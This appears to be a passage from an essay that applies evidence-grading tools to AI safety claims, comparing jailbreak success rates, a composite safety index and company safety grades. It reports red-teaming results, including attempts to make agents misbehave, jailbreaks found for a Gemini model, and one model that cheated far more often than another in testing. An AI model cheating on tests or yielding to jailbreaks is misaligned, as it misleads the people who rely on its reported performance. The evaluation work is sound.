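In a public competition in spring 2025, people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to misbehave as agents, and 62,000 of those attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). In the experiment with repeated plain requests, Chouldechova and colleagues got at least one harmful answer from Llama 2 7B Chat for 83% of requests. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the first counts every attempt separately and the second counts a request as a success if any of its repeated tries worked. The 24-fold difference therefore doesn't show that Llama was 24 times as easy to break.

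The metric decides this case, because one rate is a share of attempts and the other is a share of requests that each had 50 attempts. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, 83% within 50 attempts would correspond to

1 − (1 − 0.83)^(1/50) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5% per attempt, almost the same as in the competition. But requests differ, and when they do, the average chance per attempt must be higher than this. Chu and colleagues measured 31% for single attempts on the same model, with a different judge and possibly different settings. The ratio between the two publications could therefore be about 24, 9 or 1, depending on which figure the reader uses.

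The competition's result would also look very different as the share of targets on which at least one attempt succeeded. If every model faced all 44 harmful behaviours, there were 968 combinations of model and behaviour, with an average of 64 successful attempts each. At least one attempt could have succeeded on nearly every combination, even though only 3.4% of all attempts did.

The comparison's rating starts at low because different parties ran the tests, and drops to very low because the metrics don't match. Larger samples wouldn't help. The rating would change if both teams had saved their answers to the same requests, so that one judge could rescore them and count single attempts. If the rescored results showed a clear gap, the comparison might deserve a moderate rating.

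#### First place on a composite index

Suppose a model ranks first on the Artificial Analysis Safety Index and its developer calls it the safest model available. One operator ran the tests, so the claim again starts with a rating of high, and few enough models are missing that a reader can check them. The difficulty is the property claimed, because "safest" depends on how the index's five parts are weighted, and the operator's weights may not match the reader's. GRADE raters would rate each part separately and leave the weighting to whoever makes the decision.

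If the index is an ordinary weighted average, first place at least means that no other listed model scored better on every part. But these scores are measurements, and the top model's score is often inflated by chance.

The evidence that the model is the safest available is rated low. It loses one level because the index covers only some harms and leaves out most of what agents do, and another because the ranking may depend on the weights and on chance. If the model led on all five parts of the index by more than the margin of error, the weights wouldn't matter, and the evidence for the narrower claim that it handles these kinds of request best could return to high.

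#### A company's grade as evidence about its model

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a higher grade (2.66) than OpenAI (2.28). A buyer might take this as evidence that Claude is safer than GPT. Assessors using ROBIS could reject that argument at the relevance stage, before looking at any data, because the institute's index grades companies and the buyer is asking about models. Benchmarks probably account for between 7% and 17% of the overall grade.

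A company also has only one grade, which can't describe all its models when they behave very differently. In Gray Swan's test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon.

The grade is therefore very weak evidence about a model. More reviewers or a more precise average wouldn't make it stronger. A buyer would do better to look up the benchmark results behind the grade and judge those by the same five questions.

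The grade is better evidence about how a company conducts itself, which matters to a customer who will depend on the company to disclose incidents. How much the average gap of 0.38 between the two companies means depends on how closely the seven reviewers agreed. If the gap varied from reviewer to reviewer with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average would have a standard error of 0.5/√7, or 0.19, which is about half the gap. If the reviewers disagreed more than that, the gap could easily be noise. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so customers can't check.

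### When models change within months

A critic could object that these tools were made for medicine, where many teams study the same treatment over many years. An AI developer, by contrast, may replace a model before a second team has finished testing it.

The objection is strongest for inconsistency. Raters can't check whether studies agree when there is only one, and nearly all pairs of model and benchmark have results from only one party. Raters in Hartling's study could mark consistency as "unknown", which would be the right rating for most AI scores. Looking for missing results is also harder, because ROB-ME relies on trial plans and AI developers rarely file any.

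Three of the five questions still apply in full when models change rapidly: whether a reader can trace a number, whether the metric is the same, and whether the gap is larger than the error. Each concerns one comparison at one time. Rapid change makes tracing more important, since a score reported without an exact model version may describe a model that no longer exists. The question of who is missing applies only in part, because a reader can still see which current models have no results but can seldom tell which results a developer has withheld.

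It is also still worth asking whether the test bears on the property claimed, but the answer goes out of date. GRADE lets raters treat evidence from a different group of patients as indirect, and a result for last year's model is indirect evidence about this year's in the same sense. A buyer also cannot assume that the newer model is at least as dependable. Princeton University researchers tested 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly.

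Benchmarks last longer than models, so repeated studies can still build up knowledge about a test, such as how often its judge is wrong. But benchmarks also become less informative as developers train on them or scores approach the maximum. McGregor and colleagues gave 20 of the 26 benchmarks they assessed 11 points or fewer out of 100 for longevity. They checked whether higher-scoring benchmarks last longer, but had only seven to compare, too few to draw a conclusion.

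FAR.AI found jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, which gives someone choosing Gemini 4 Neon in December a reason to ask Google what has changed. As evidence about the newer model, that result should drop at least one level, or two if Google has also replaced the filters around the model.
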